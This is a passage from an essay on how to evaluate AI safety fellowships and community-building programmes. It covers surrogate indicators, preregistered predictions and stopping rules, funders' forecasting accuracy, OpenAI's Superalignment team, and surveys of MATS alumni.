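But there were exceptions. Facebook stopped filtering out clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month they were more active than other users, but after two years they were less active. YouTube made the opposite change, showing people fewer "trashy" videos, and viewing fell at first but had recovered and risen after three months. In both cases the early measure recorded people's immediate response, while the late outcome depended on whether they found the service worthwhile. Similarly, a capacity-building program such as a fellowship could have excellent early figures and poor later ones if it attracts people by offering money and prestige.

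Sigerson and colleagues also report that it is often hard to find a surrogate that predicts better than the simplest one, the short-run version of the outcome. This helps explain the success in California, where early employment predicted later employment. Reduced AI risk has no obvious short-run version, because nearly everyone expects a year to pass without an AI catastrophe, with or without the fellowship.

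### Five common indicators

Organisations that train people or build communities commonly report headcount, applications, publications, money raised and access to officials. The table shows which links in the fellowship's theory of impact each measure provides evidence about, and why the measure might rise even if the theory were false.

| Indicator | Link it informs | Why it could rise anyway | A more informative measure |
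| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of graduates in safety jobs | Enters and Stays | Employers are hiring | The gap between fellows and near misses after two and five years |
| Applications | None directly, since people apply before they enter | AI is in the news, or the stipend went up | The share of applicants who had no other plan to enter the field |
| Publications | Stays, weakly | There are more conferences, or software makes papers quicker to write | Whether people who decide on releases use the findings |
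| Money raised | None | Donors have become richer or more worried about AI | Whether donors who have seen the near-miss comparison give again |
| Access to officials | Reaches | Officials are meeting everyone with a view on AI | Whether officials asked for advice before deciding, and then acted on it |

Some of these indicators can rise because a link is failing. The number of strong applicants may surge because many able people already want to work on AI safety. If so, more of the fellows would have entered the field without the fellowship, and the first link is weaker than the directors believe.

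Access to officials has a similar problem. Just as companies may promote people who don't make trouble, officials may keep inviting people who avoid awkward subjects. The number of meetings could then rise while the fourth link, speaking up even when it hurts the speaker, weakened.

Funding is the easiest early sign to over-interpret, because a large grant shows that somebody with a lot at stake believes in the programme. That belief is informative if the funder has investigated the links in the theory of impact herself, but a grant based on headcount and applications adds no evidence beyond those figures.

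The five indicators also tend to rise together. Suppose a success on each has a likelihood ratio of 1.125, as it does for indicator A. If the indicators were independent, five successes would have a combined ratio of 1.8 and raise the donor's probability from 0.5 to 0.64. But if a surge of interest in AI causes all five, the last four add almost nothing to the first, and her probability should stay close to 0.53. Multiple indicators help more when they capture different routes to the outcome. Athey and colleagues recommend using several surrogates for this reason, since schooling, for example, can affect wages through language, mathematical and social skills.

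### What happens when an indicator becomes a target

An indicator can stop predicting the later outcome once people have a reason to improve it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Athey and colleagues give the example of online advertising. If a shop's past adverts were all informative, the people who clicked on them were interested in the product, so clicks predicted sales. If the shop then rewards its advertisers for clicks, they can write clickbait, which attracts extra clicks from people who don't want the product. Similarly, teachers who drill their pupils for a particular test can weaken the link between test scores and later success.

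The surrogate index's comparability assumption has failed, because the new people reached a high score in a different way from the people in the old data.

Indicator B can also be distorted. Suppose a funder announces that she will renew the fellowship's grant only if fellows beat near misses by 15 percentage points. The directors could admit people who already have offers of safety jobs, give graduates short contracts that end just after the two-year mark, or count any job at an AI company as a safety job. Even an honest selector who knows about the target may start to favor applicants with job offers.

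Suppose this pressure raises the probability of B from 0.8 to 0.9 if the first link holds, and from 0.2 to 0.6 if it does not. A success now has a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 and raises the donor's probability that the link holds from 0.5 to 0.6, rather than to 0.8 as before. A failure has a ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25 and lowers her probability to 0.2, the same as before. With these numbers, the target makes success much weaker evidence for the first link but leaves failure equally strong evidence against it. If the directors do everything they can to widen the gap and still fall short, the donor has good reason to doubt the link.

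The funder can protect the indicator by reducing the directors' control over it. Someone outside the fellowship could identify the near misses before anyone knows how their careers turn out, and could decide which jobs count. The funder could also pick ten fellows at random each year and find out in detail what they do at work. The directors can't easily prepare for that, because they don't know whom she will pick or which details will interest her.

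### Working without a validated surrogate

No one has validated an early outcome as a surrogate for reduced AI risk. Researchers would need cases where they could observe both the early outcome and how much risk later fell, with and without the work, and they have no such cases for AI catastrophe. So there is no established rate for converting a number of placements or papers into an amount of risk reduced.

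Researchers can still validate surrogates for the early and middle links. MATS could check whether people from its winter 2023–24 programme who took safety jobs straight away are more likely to be in the field now than those who didn't. If it kept records of applicants it narrowly rejected, it could also check whether early jobs predict the same later careers for them as for participants, which would test the Prentice condition for the "stays" link. Athey and colleagues propose a "library" of surrogates that have worked in several studies. AI safety training programmes could build a small one for careers, because careers last only decades and the early parts of many are already on record.

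The later links have no such record, but fellows' responses to small decisions are close to a short-run version of the outcome. Before a fellow has the chance to stop a dangerous release, she will probably see a rushed test or an overconfident report. The directors could ask whether she objected, how it affected her position, and whether the plan changed, and then check her answers with colleagues. This requires a comparability assumption of its own, that people and companies behave in large matters roughly as they do in small ones. That may not hold, since a company that accepts a week's delay may well refuse a year's. But if no fellow has objected to anything in four years of having the chance, the claim that half of them will object when the stakes are highest looks much less likely.

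The directors should look for harm in the same places by asking whether any fellow has reassured colleagues who were right to worry or helped release a system sooner. CAST could detect harm because its researchers counted deaths as well as extra beats. If the directors recorded only fellows' jobs and objections, they would miss this kind of harm even if it were common.

Athey and colleagues point out that when surrogacy fails, a well-run experiment still measures the programme's effect on the early outcomes. The donor could therefore have good evidence that the fellowship increased the number of people working in AI safety. To claim that it reduced the risk of catastrophe, she has to rely on her own probabilities for the remaining links, and she should show them separately so that others can disagree with them.

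## Writing dated predictions and stopping rules in advance

Indicator B, the gap between the shares of fellows and near misses in safety jobs, can test the directors' claim only if they predict the gap before they see the figures. Otherwise they could call a gap of 9 percentage points "a clear advantage", or take a gap of zero as a sign that the fellowship inspires even the people it turns away.

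### What a usable prediction contains

A usable prediction includes a quantity, a threshold, a date and a probability. It also needs a resolution rule that states who will decide whether the prediction came true, from what data and when, and a stopping rule that states what result will lead the work to end or shrink. The directors of the invented fellowship might write the following before the first class starts in 2027.

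| Part | What the directors write |
| --- | --- |
| Quantity | The share of fellows in safety jobs minus the share of near misses in safety jobs, 24 months after each class ends, with the classes of 2027, 2028 and 2029 pooled |
| Threshold | At least 15 percentage points |
| Date | 31 December 2031, when the last of the three classes reaches 24 months |
| Probability | 74% |
| Resolution rule | An outside evaluator lists 50 near misses a year before each class starts, and publishes the result by 31 March 2032. A safety job is one whose main purpose is to reduce risks from AI, which takes up at least half the working week and lasts at least a year. If she cannot trace 90% of each group, the prediction counts as failed |
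| Stopping rule | If the gap is below 5 points, the fellowship admits no more classes |

The 74% comes from the probabilities given earlier for indicator B, which were 0.8 if the first link holds and 0.2 if it doesn't. If the directors are 90% confident that the link holds, they should give B a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The donor is 50% confident, so by the same formula the donor should write down 50%.

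If the prediction fails, the donor's confidence in the link drops from 50% to 20%, but the directors' confidence drops only from 90% to 69%. The directors would still think the fellowship probably works and would want to continue, so the two sides should agree on the stopping rule before either knows the result.

Pooling three classes reduces the role of luck. With 100 fellows and 50 near misses, the gap for a single class has a standard error of about 9 points, so a fellowship that made no difference would still reach 15 points about 4% of the time. With three classes the standard error is about 5 points, and the chance falls to about 0.1%. (The 0.2 in the donor's estimate is much higher because she also allows for selectors who pick people who would have succeeded anyway.)

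The stopping threshold is lower than the prediction's threshold to reduce the risk of ending a good programme. With three classes pooled, a fellowship with a true gap of 15 points would show a gap below 5 points only about 2% of the time, while one with no true gap would do so about 84% of the time. Pooling delays the result, and the donor will pay for at least two more classes, at $5 million each, before she sees it. She could check the first class alone in early 2030, but a fellowship with a true gap of 15 points would then fall below the stopping threshold about one time in eight.

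The directors could also pass this test and still be wrong about the size of the effect. A gap of 16 points would fulfil the prediction. But if the near misses are a fair comparison, it would suggest the fellowship makes the difference for about 16 fellows in 100, not the 50 they claim. The chance that a given fellow changes a decision would then be about 0.006 instead of 0.018. The evaluator should therefore publish the size of the gap as well as whether it reached 15 points.

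### What preregistration prevents

Scientists have a similar practice called preregistration, in which they publicly post their hypotheses, study design and analysis plan before they collect or look at the data. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) explains that this should prevent HARKing and p-hacking. HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", means finding a pattern in the data and presenting it as if it had been expected all along. P-hacking means choosing an analysis because it gives a statistically significant result, usually one that chance would produce less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect.

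Without meaning to deceive anyone, the fellowship's directors could compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection on jobs, salaries, publications and conference talks after 12, 18 and 24 months, then report whichever comparison looked best. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effect, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

A registered report is a stricter form of preregistration. *Cortex*, a journal of brain research, introduced it in 2013, and *Practical routes to preregistration* describes how it works. Reviewers judge the plan before the researchers collect any data. If the editor accepts the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the agreed methods. Later changes must be minor and need the editor's approval.

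Research on psychic powers provides some of the most telling evidence for registered reports, because most scientists are confident that the true effect is zero. *Registered reports*, an analysis of an early version of the format, compared 25 registered papers on extrasensory perception and psychokinesis with 35 ordinary ones. In the ordinary papers, 28.4% of the statistical tests were significant, compared with 8.4% in the registered papers, which is not far from the 5% or so that chance alone would produce.

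Van den Akker and colleagues cite Scheel and others' comparison of papers in mainstream psychology, in which 96% of ordinary papers reported a positive result for their first hypothesis, against 44% of registered reports. This may be partly because researchers choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt, but a 96% success rate is still hard to believe.

Preregistration without a journal's advance commitment to publish has a weaker record. Van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. They expected the preregistered studies to have fewer positive results and smaller effects, but found neither difference, though the preregistered studies did have larger samples. The comparison is imperfect because researchers chose whether to preregister, but it suggests that a plan does much less good if nobody else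 enforces it.

Van den Akker and colleagues cite a comparison in which 43% of preregistered studies had a stopping rule, against 2% of other studies. In an experiment, the rule specifies when to stop collecting data. Without one, a researcher can keep adding participants until the result looks good, and a director can similarly keep asking for one more class.

*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a test in which 353 researchers rated registered reports against ordinary papers on similar topics. The researchers rated the registered reports as more rigorous and no less novel, which is some evidence against the worry that fixing a plan in advance makes the work dull. To borrow the format, the fellowship could have the donor and the evaluator approve the table above before the first class starts, and have the donor promise to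 publish the result whatever it is. The directors could still report anything else they noticed if they labelled it as a later discovery.

### What happened when two funders scored their forecasts

Some funders already make predictions about their grants. Staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) could include predictions in the internal case for a grant, with a percentage and a date. One prediction gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by 1 January 2018. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) reports that staff had made 2,850 such predictions by March 2022. Of these, 1,345 were ready to score, and staff had marked 743 as true or false.

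Of the other 602, staff had not yet scored 487, often because they were waiting to see whether to renew the grant. They had given up on 115, in some cases because the wording was too vague or checking would have taken too long. A further 57 predictions had no end date, so nobody could ever mark them false, because the event might still happen. The prediction "this community will matter later" has the same problem.

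Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a single prediction it is

Brier score = (p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives 90% to an event that happens scores 0.01, and if it doesn't happen she scores 0.81. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217, which is only a little better than that.

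A forecaster can get a mediocre score for different reasons, and Prieto's workshop talk *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022) separates them:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

Miscalibration is the mismatch between stated confidence and results. If a forecaster gives 60% to each of a hundred events, about 60 should happen. Resolution measures how well she separates the events that will happen from those that won't. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen. It is highest, at 0.25, when half of them do, as was roughly the case here.

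A forecaster who knew that half of all predictions came true could say 50% every time and be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts would not help anyone choose between grants. Open Philanthropy's staff were well calibrated, but their resolution, which measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't, was only 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. Prieto reports a colleague's explanation that good calibration may only require knowing the limits of one's knowledge, while resolution requires research. Staff made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes.

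Their calibration was worst when they felt most certain. Only five of the eight predictions they made with more than 90% confidence came true. Eight is a small sample, but if each prediction had a 95% chance of coming true, the chance of three or more failing would be less than 1%. They did well on predictions made with between 80% and 90% confidence, where 34 of 41 came true.

The staff who made the predictions usually also scored them. Prieto warns that they may have chosen easier events or read ambiguous results in their own favor, perhaps without noticing. Nobody knows whether they did, but even a small amount would matter. A 70% prediction scores 0.09 if it is marked true and 0.49 if it is marked false, and lower scores are better. If staff had generously marked 5% of their predictions true instead of false, each at 70% confidence, their average score would have improved by 0.02, which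 is more than half of their 0.033 advantage over always predicting 50%.

Open Philanthropy hesitated to have outsiders score predictions because of confidentiality, the background knowledge required, and the demands on grantees. Those reasons apply less to the fellowship, since an outsider can find out whether someone has a job. Prieto also mentioned that some colleagues saw little value in predictions unconnected to decisions. A stopping rule ties a prediction to a decision, but it also gives people more reason to cheat, which makes an outside scorer more important.

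GiveWell, which recommends grants to global health programmes, has a similar record. Its researchers made 660 forecasts about grants between 2021 and 2023, and GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) analyses the 198 that had resolved. The researchers slightly overestimated the chances of events they thought were likely and slightly underestimated the chances of events they thought were unlikely. For example, their forecasts between 10% and 20% averaged 17%, but 25% of those events happened.

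In January 2022, GiveWell's researchers gave a 60% chance that their estimate of a water programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023. By that April, they did not have enough new data to update the estimate. They concluded that they and the organisations they fund are often too optimistic about timelines. The fellowship's directors should therefore check that the evaluator can get the job data by the date they choose.

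Both records are mostly about what grantees would do within a few years, not whether the grants caused it, so good calibration on milestones is only weak evidence that a funder is right about impact.

### Forecasts over ten years or more

Only 13% of Open Philanthropy's predictions were for four or more years ahead. These were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but Prieto suspects that staff made long-range predictions only when the question looked easy. The fellowship's claim runs to 2035, so the record of longer forecasts matters more than that of shorter ones.

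Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to learn from forecasts made at least ten years ahead, but could not learn much because so many were too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it did not define "reliable". Another was that a central data store with "wide access" would exist between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that early versions of the internet could make that true in different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions.

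Even precise forecasts could be hard to check. In 1967, someone predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000, but one of the two sources that researchers later found counted people aged 15 and over, and the sources disagreed. Few forecasters had given probabilities, and Muehlhauser could seldom compare their forecasts with a simple rule such as extending the past trend. As far as he could tell, even the people who ran the best-known forecasting exercises never checked whether their forecasts had come true.

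Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. The forecasters gave probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for other forecasters. On borders, specialists had no advantage, scoring 0.097 compared with 0.092.

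These scores are far better than Open Philanthropy's 0.217 partly because the events were much rarer. Only 5 of the 42 nuclear questions ended in a change within 25 years, so someone who always predicted 0% would have scored about 0.12 over that period. The nuclear specialists clearly beat that rule at both 10 and 25 years, which is evidence that some long-range forecasting is possible.

The evidence is thin, though. Tetlock and colleagues had only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They also chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and a companion piece, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, suggests that most of the questions may have been easier than those in other tournaments. Errors still grew as forecasts extended further into the future, by about 0.002 a year for nuclear weapons and 0.005 for borders. The influence of an AI safety community probably changes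 faster than borders do, and nobody has a list of past cases from which to calculate a base rate.

A theory of impact is also harder to forecast than a border, because it concerns the difference an action makes. In *Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* (2024), David Rhys Bernard and a co-author asked 511 people to predict the effects of seven randomised trials after at least five years, and collected 25,980 forecasts. Experienced forecasters and academics did better than members of the public, but neither group consistently beat simple benchmarks. Giving people forecasting advice or more details about the trial did not noticeably help.

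Bernard reported on the funding site Manifund, in *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, that every group was also overconfident, although the experienced forecasters were less so. Before the project began, he was 75% sure that he could recruit 30 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) if he got the money. He got the money but didn't recruit 30, and he reported that he had been "significantly overconfident". Anyone can see that his forecast missed, because he had named a number and a condition, though one miss at 75% doesn't show that someone is a bad forecaster.

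*Forecasting Social Science*, an analysis of 100 projects on a prediction platform, found that forecasters overestimated effects on average, although projects with higher average forecasts tended to have larger effects. The directors' 74% is therefore probably too high. The directors could also ask outside forecasters for a probability and compare both estimates with a simple benchmark, such as the average gap at similar fellowships.

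Forecasters' short-run scores may also not show which of them to trust about the long run. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about long-term dangers, including AI. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, and the two groups did about equally well.

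### How much silence should count

Years without any visible effect are evidence against an indirect theory if its supporters state beforehand how long they expect to wait.

Suppose that, if the claim is true, the first visible effect is equally likely to arrive at any moment, given that it hasn't arrived already. The waiting time then follows an exponential distribution. If the average wait is m years, the probability of seeing nothing for t years is

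P(silence for t years | claim is true) = e^(−t/m)

If we assume that no effect ever appears when the claim is false, the probability of seeing no effect in that case is 1, and the likelihood ratio is e^(−t/m).

If the average wait for a visible effect is 5 years, five years without one give a likelihood ratio of e⁻¹, or 0.37, so a person who began at 50% drops to 0.37 ÷ 1.37 = 27%. After ten years without one, the ratio is e⁻², or 0.135, and the person's probability is 12%.

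| Silent years | Probability if the average wait is 5 years | Probability if the average wait is 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 15 | 0.05 | 0.32 |

Suppose that after five years without results, a supporter says that such work takes 20 years on average. Her probability goes back up from 0.27 to 0.44, although she has learned nothing in the community's favor. She could raise the estimate like this every five years and her probability would never fall far below 50%, so the expected waiting time has to be fixed in advance.

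If she doesn't know how long the wait should be, she can say so at the start, for example by giving equal weight to average waits of 5 and 20 years. The probability of five silent years if the claim is true is then 0.57, halfway between 0.37 and 0.78. After five silent years, her confidence in the claim falls to 0.36, and the weight she gives the 20-year average, assuming the claim is true, rises from 50% to 68%. She can therefore expect a longer wait only if she also becomes less confident in the claim.

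The exponential distribution is convenient but doesn't suit every theory. Fellows may need three years before they can achieve anything, the lag MacAskill assumed for student groups. If the effect can't appear in the first three years and then takes another two on average, the average wait is still five years. Three years without an effect now leave the probability unchanged, and five still reduce it to 0.27, but ten reduce it to 0.03. A supporter who asks for patience early on should therefore accept a larger drop in the probability if the effect still hasn't appeared much later.

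Some work, such as confidential advice to a minister, might also succeed without anyone seeing it. If half of all true effects would stay hidden, the absence of a visible effect can never push the likelihood ratio below one half, so someone who starts at 50% can never fall below 33% on that evidence, however long they wait. Such a claim may be true, but anyone who makes it should admit at the start how little they can learn about it by waiting, and should look for someone who can check the confidential record.

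If a theory predicts impact during crises, the number of crises that pass without impact is better evidence against it than the number of years. For example, a community that expects to matter when an AI company suffers a serious breach should count the breaches after which no one asks for its help. The prediction should still have an end date, in case no suitable breach occurs.

### A four-year goal at OpenAI

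In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team aimed to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

OpenAI's plan was far more specific than most in AI safety. It had a date, July 2027, and a rough resolution rule, which was that a solution would have to convince researchers in machine learning and safety. But OpenAI didn't say how many researchers, or who would ask them. It acknowledged that it might not succeed without giving a probability, and it named no result that would make it stop or change course.

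The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

What someone can learn from this depends on what she predicted. If she predicted that OpenAI would solve the problem by July 2027, her prediction is still open. If she predicted that this team would solve it given four years and the promised resources, nobody can score her prediction, because the condition was not met. Open Philanthropy's staff left such predictions unassessed.

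But if she had predicted that OpenAI would keep the team going for four years, she was wrong, and that matters for anyone who plans to gain influence inside an AI company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a team has an 80% chance of lasting four years if companies' safety commitments are reliable and a 30% chance if they aren't. The team's early end then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.7 = 0.29. Someone who was 50% confident that the commitments are reliable should drop to 22%. This is only one case, though, and the departure of two leaders could break up a team even at a company whose commitments are reliable.

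The pledge of computing power could have given an earlier warning. Because the pledge was for a specific share, OpenAI could have published every three months how much the team had used. It set no such schedule, so outsiders could not check whether it was keeping the promise.

A supporter might reply that the team's value survives in its members, since Leike went on to lead similar research at Anthropic. That may be true, but it is a separate claim about career capital and needs its own dated prediction.

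The fellowship could also close before its prediction comes due. The directors can add a sentence to the resolution rule that requires the evaluator to follow every class that has finished, even if the fellowship has shut down. The donor should pay her in advance.

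## Measuring what would have happened anyway

In the hypothetical fellowship, the evaluator compares fellows with applicants who were narrowly rejected, but the best-known evidence that capacity building changes careers has no such comparison group. It comes from funders who ask people what influenced them and from training programmes that count where their alumni work.

### What 329 people named as their influences

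Coefficient Giving's capacity building team ran surveys in 2020 and 2023. Asya Bergal says the team asked a few hundred people who were working on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had influenced their careers. Respondents included staff at AI companies and at technical and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. In one question, they named their four most important influences without being given a list, so they could answer "my partner" as easily as a programme.

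In 2023, 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. The table lists the four most common answers, followed by two training programmes whose organisers are now among the team's biggest grantees.

| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share of 329 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
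| The writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early author on AI risk | 37 | 11% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, BlueDot Impact's online course | 5 | 2% |

The low numbers for MATS and BlueDot are only weak evidence against them. The survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, and MATS ran its first programme in the winter of 2021–22. The answers also don't show how many people took BlueDot's course, so five mentions could be a high or very low rate.

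Bergal gives the main caveats. The team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through capacity-building organisations. Respondents also knew that Coefficient Giving was asking, which may have brought the programmes it funds to mind. The team tries to correct for some of this when it uses the data.

The sampling alone could change the result a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the respondents had close ties to the funded organisations, and that 80% of them named a funded programme, compared with 40% of the other half. Overall, 60% of respondents would have named one. If only a tenth of the field has close ties, the figure for the field would be 44%.

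The survey is still strong evidence against the skeptical view that people in the field got there without these programmes playing any part they remember. A more moderate skeptic thinks the programmes mostly attract people who were already on their way. She would also expect many of them to name a programme, because that is where they met their friends and first colleagues. If a result like this has a probability of 0.8 when the programmes change many careers and 0.5 when they change few, the likelihood ratio is 1.6, and someone who thought it 50% likely that they change many careers should move to about 62%.

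Several organisations can also claim credit for the same person's career. Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that he had expected to go into finance by default. He credits a summer programme called ESPR, the effective altruism group at Cambridge, a careers call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships. Losing any one of these would have changed his career if he needed all four, but not if any three would have been enough. His list of top influences would look the same in both cases, and adding up the careers each organisation claims would count him four times.

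### Two histories behind the same survey result

The 60% is the share of people in the field who credit a programme, but a donor needs to know how many people the programmes added, and at what cost. Two hypothetical histories show how much these measures can differ. In both, the field has 300 people and a survey reaches all of them.

| | History A | History B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who took part in a programme | 200 | 2,000 |
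| Participants now in the field, all of whom name a programme | 180 | 180 |
| Participants who left or never entered | 20 | 1,820 |
| People in the field who name no programme | 120 | 120 |
| Survey result | 60% | 60% |
| Participants now in the field who would have come anyway | 20 | 170 |
| People the programmes added | 160 | 10 |

In history A, the programmes added one person for every 1.25 participants, and in history B one for every 200. The survey can't show which history occurred, however large its sample, because it excludes the people who left, and those who stayed can't observe what their lives would have been without the programme.

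The survey also leaves out people whom the programme put off. Clumsy outreach can alienate people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, which Bergal lists among the possible harms of capacity building. If a badly run university group drives away three able students and recruits one, the survey will include only the recruit.

### Where MATS alumni work

A programme can avoid part of this problem by trying to contact everyone who took part. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ended in summer 2023. According to MATS's analysis, 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities.

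If the 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, about 85 of roughly 157 alumni did not reply. The share of all alumni in safety work could have been anywhere from 36%, if none of those 85 were in safety, to 90%, if they all were. Neither extreme is likely. The 1.4% is a fair estimate only if alumni working on capabilities were as willing as the others to answer a survey from an AI safety programme.

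The figure for capabilities is also based on very few people. MATS first published it as 7%, then corrected it after finding that it had counted two people from a later programme and two who had replied late. Including the two late replies would make the figure 4.1%, though MATS considers that misleading because it left out other late replies.

The 78% figure depends on the definition of safety work. Independent research can be a funded project or a gap between jobs, and one respondent reported applying for safety positions for years. Under the invented fellowship's stricter definition, some of the independent researchers might not count as doing safety work.

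MATS has since published a similar figure for a larger group, reporting in its call for summer 2026 applicants that 80% of those who graduated before 2025 work in AI safety or security. *Where do MATS alumni go?* (2026), an unsigned analysis of MATS's data, describes a survey from the third quarter of 2025 with 123 respondents. MATS later counted 446 fellows in all, so the response rate was perhaps three in ten. The analysis should be read with caution, because its table puts between 83% and 100% of each cohort's respondents at AI safety organisations, while its text gives a range of 50% to 80% or more. It treats the results as an upper bound on MATS's effect, since engaged and successful alumni are more likely to reply.

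None of these figures measures what would have happened without MATS, but MATS has asked scholars about that too. In its retrospective on winter 2023–24, 24% of scholars thought they might otherwise have spent the winter on independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% on such research with one. Scholars could give more than one answer, so between 24% and 37% thought they might have done alignment research anyway. 21% thought they might have worked at a technology company on something else. These answers are useful, but they cover only that winter, not the rest of the scholars' careers.

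In *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (MATS, 2023), Ryan Kidd, MATS's director, responds to the worry that such programmes bring new people into AI who end up advancing capabilities. He says that most scholars would have worked in AI or machine learning regardless, and that MATS recruits mainly through AI safety and effective altruism channels to find people who want to reduce catastrophic risk. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of doing harm, but it weakens the case that MATS does good, because the more committed an applicant already is to AI safety, the less credit the programme deserves when she gets a safety job.

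### A break-even ratio that almost any result would satisfy

The same worry came up in the 2026 LessWrong discussion of Bergal's post. One commenter used the 2024 survey to calculate that about 3 MATS alumni go into capabilities for every 100 who go into safety jobs. Another wrote that "longitudinal MATS career data" gave a ratio of 8 safety roles to 1 in capabilities, or 12.5 capabilities roles for every 100 in safety. The second commenter was almost certainly Kidd, since the comment refers to "our alumni" and revises an estimate from his 2023 post.

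In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents worked in safety and 1.4% in capabilities, a ratio of about 56 to 1, so 8 to 1 is a large drop. If the 80% in safety and the 8 to 1 describe the same alumni, about 10% of them work on capabilities. Some alumni may have changed jobs since 2024, later cohorts may have made different choices, or the new data may include the kind of people who did not answer the survey, which would mean the 2024 ratio was already wrong at the time.

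The comment also estimates the break-even ratio, the mix of new safety and capabilities researchers at which a programme does as much harm as good. It says the ratio is probably about 1 safety researcher to 100 capabilities researchers, but that 1 to 10 "isn't crazy". In 2023 Kidd had thought one additional typical MATS scholar working on safety was worth 5 to 10 typical capabilities researchers.

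| | Safety to capabilities | Share in safety, counting only these two groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break-even, 2023 estimate | 1 to 5, up to 1 to 10 | 9% to 17% |
| Break-even, 2026 estimate | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| Alumni, 2024 survey | 56 to 1 | 98% |
| Alumni, 2026 comment | 8 to 1 | 89% |

A risky prediction is one that would probably fail if the claim were false. "MATS will do better than break-even" is not very risky when break-even is 1 to 100, because it fails only if more than 99% of the alumni in these two groups work on capabilities. Even someone who thinks MATS is useless would expect an AI safety programme to pass. If a supporter gives passing a probability of 0.999 and a skeptic gives it 0.99, the likelihood ratio is about 1.01.

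The threshold also became at least ten times easier to meet while the observed ratio got worse. This may be justified, for example because more people work on capabilities than in 2023, so one more may matter less. But the comment doesn't explain the new estimate. Still, MATS would have easily met the 2023 threshold too.

A skeptic's main objection should be that the 8 to 1 ratio is a count of the jobs alumni hold, while the break-even ratio concerns changes in jobs caused by the programme. Suppose a programme has 90 alumni, with 80 in safety and 10 in capabilities, and that without it the same 80 would have been in safety, but 5 of the other 10 would have had unrelated jobs. The observed ratio is 8 to 1, but the programme has added nobody to safety and five people to capabilities, which is harmful on any estimate of break-even. The programme's effect could also be better than the observed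 ratio suggests, if many of the 80 would otherwise have gone into capabilities.

MATS could make the riskier prediction that, two years after a programme, its fellows will be no more likely to be working on capabilities than the people it narrowly rejected. A skeptic who thinks the programme is a route into well-paid jobs at AI companies would expect this prediction to fail.

### Ways to build a comparison group

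The gap between fellows and near misses has two parts:

observed gap = effect of the fellowship + selection bias

Selection bias is the share of fellows who would have had safety jobs without the fellowship minus the share of narrowly rejected applicants who have them. Selectors create this bias by picking the most promising applicants.

Selection bias can account for all of an apparent benefit. *Elite Schools and Opting In* (Ge, Isaac and Miller, 2018) compared American college graduates who had applied to similar colleges. For men, the apparent advantage of attending a more selective college disappeared once the study controlled for selection, as it had in earlier research.

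The seriousness of the bias depends on how well selectors can identify the best applicants. Kidd has written that MATS accepts about 15% of applicants and rejects many who are very proficient, including some who have already done AI safety research. Competition has since increased. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), another part of the unsigned analysis, reports about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for summer 2026, or about 5%. It also reports that information from applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. A coding test helped predict who was admitted but not how mentors rated them. The test may still have kept out weak candidates, since mentors rate only those admitted. But if selectors can't tell strong applicants from slightly weaker ones, applicants who were narrowly rejected are probably a fair comparison.

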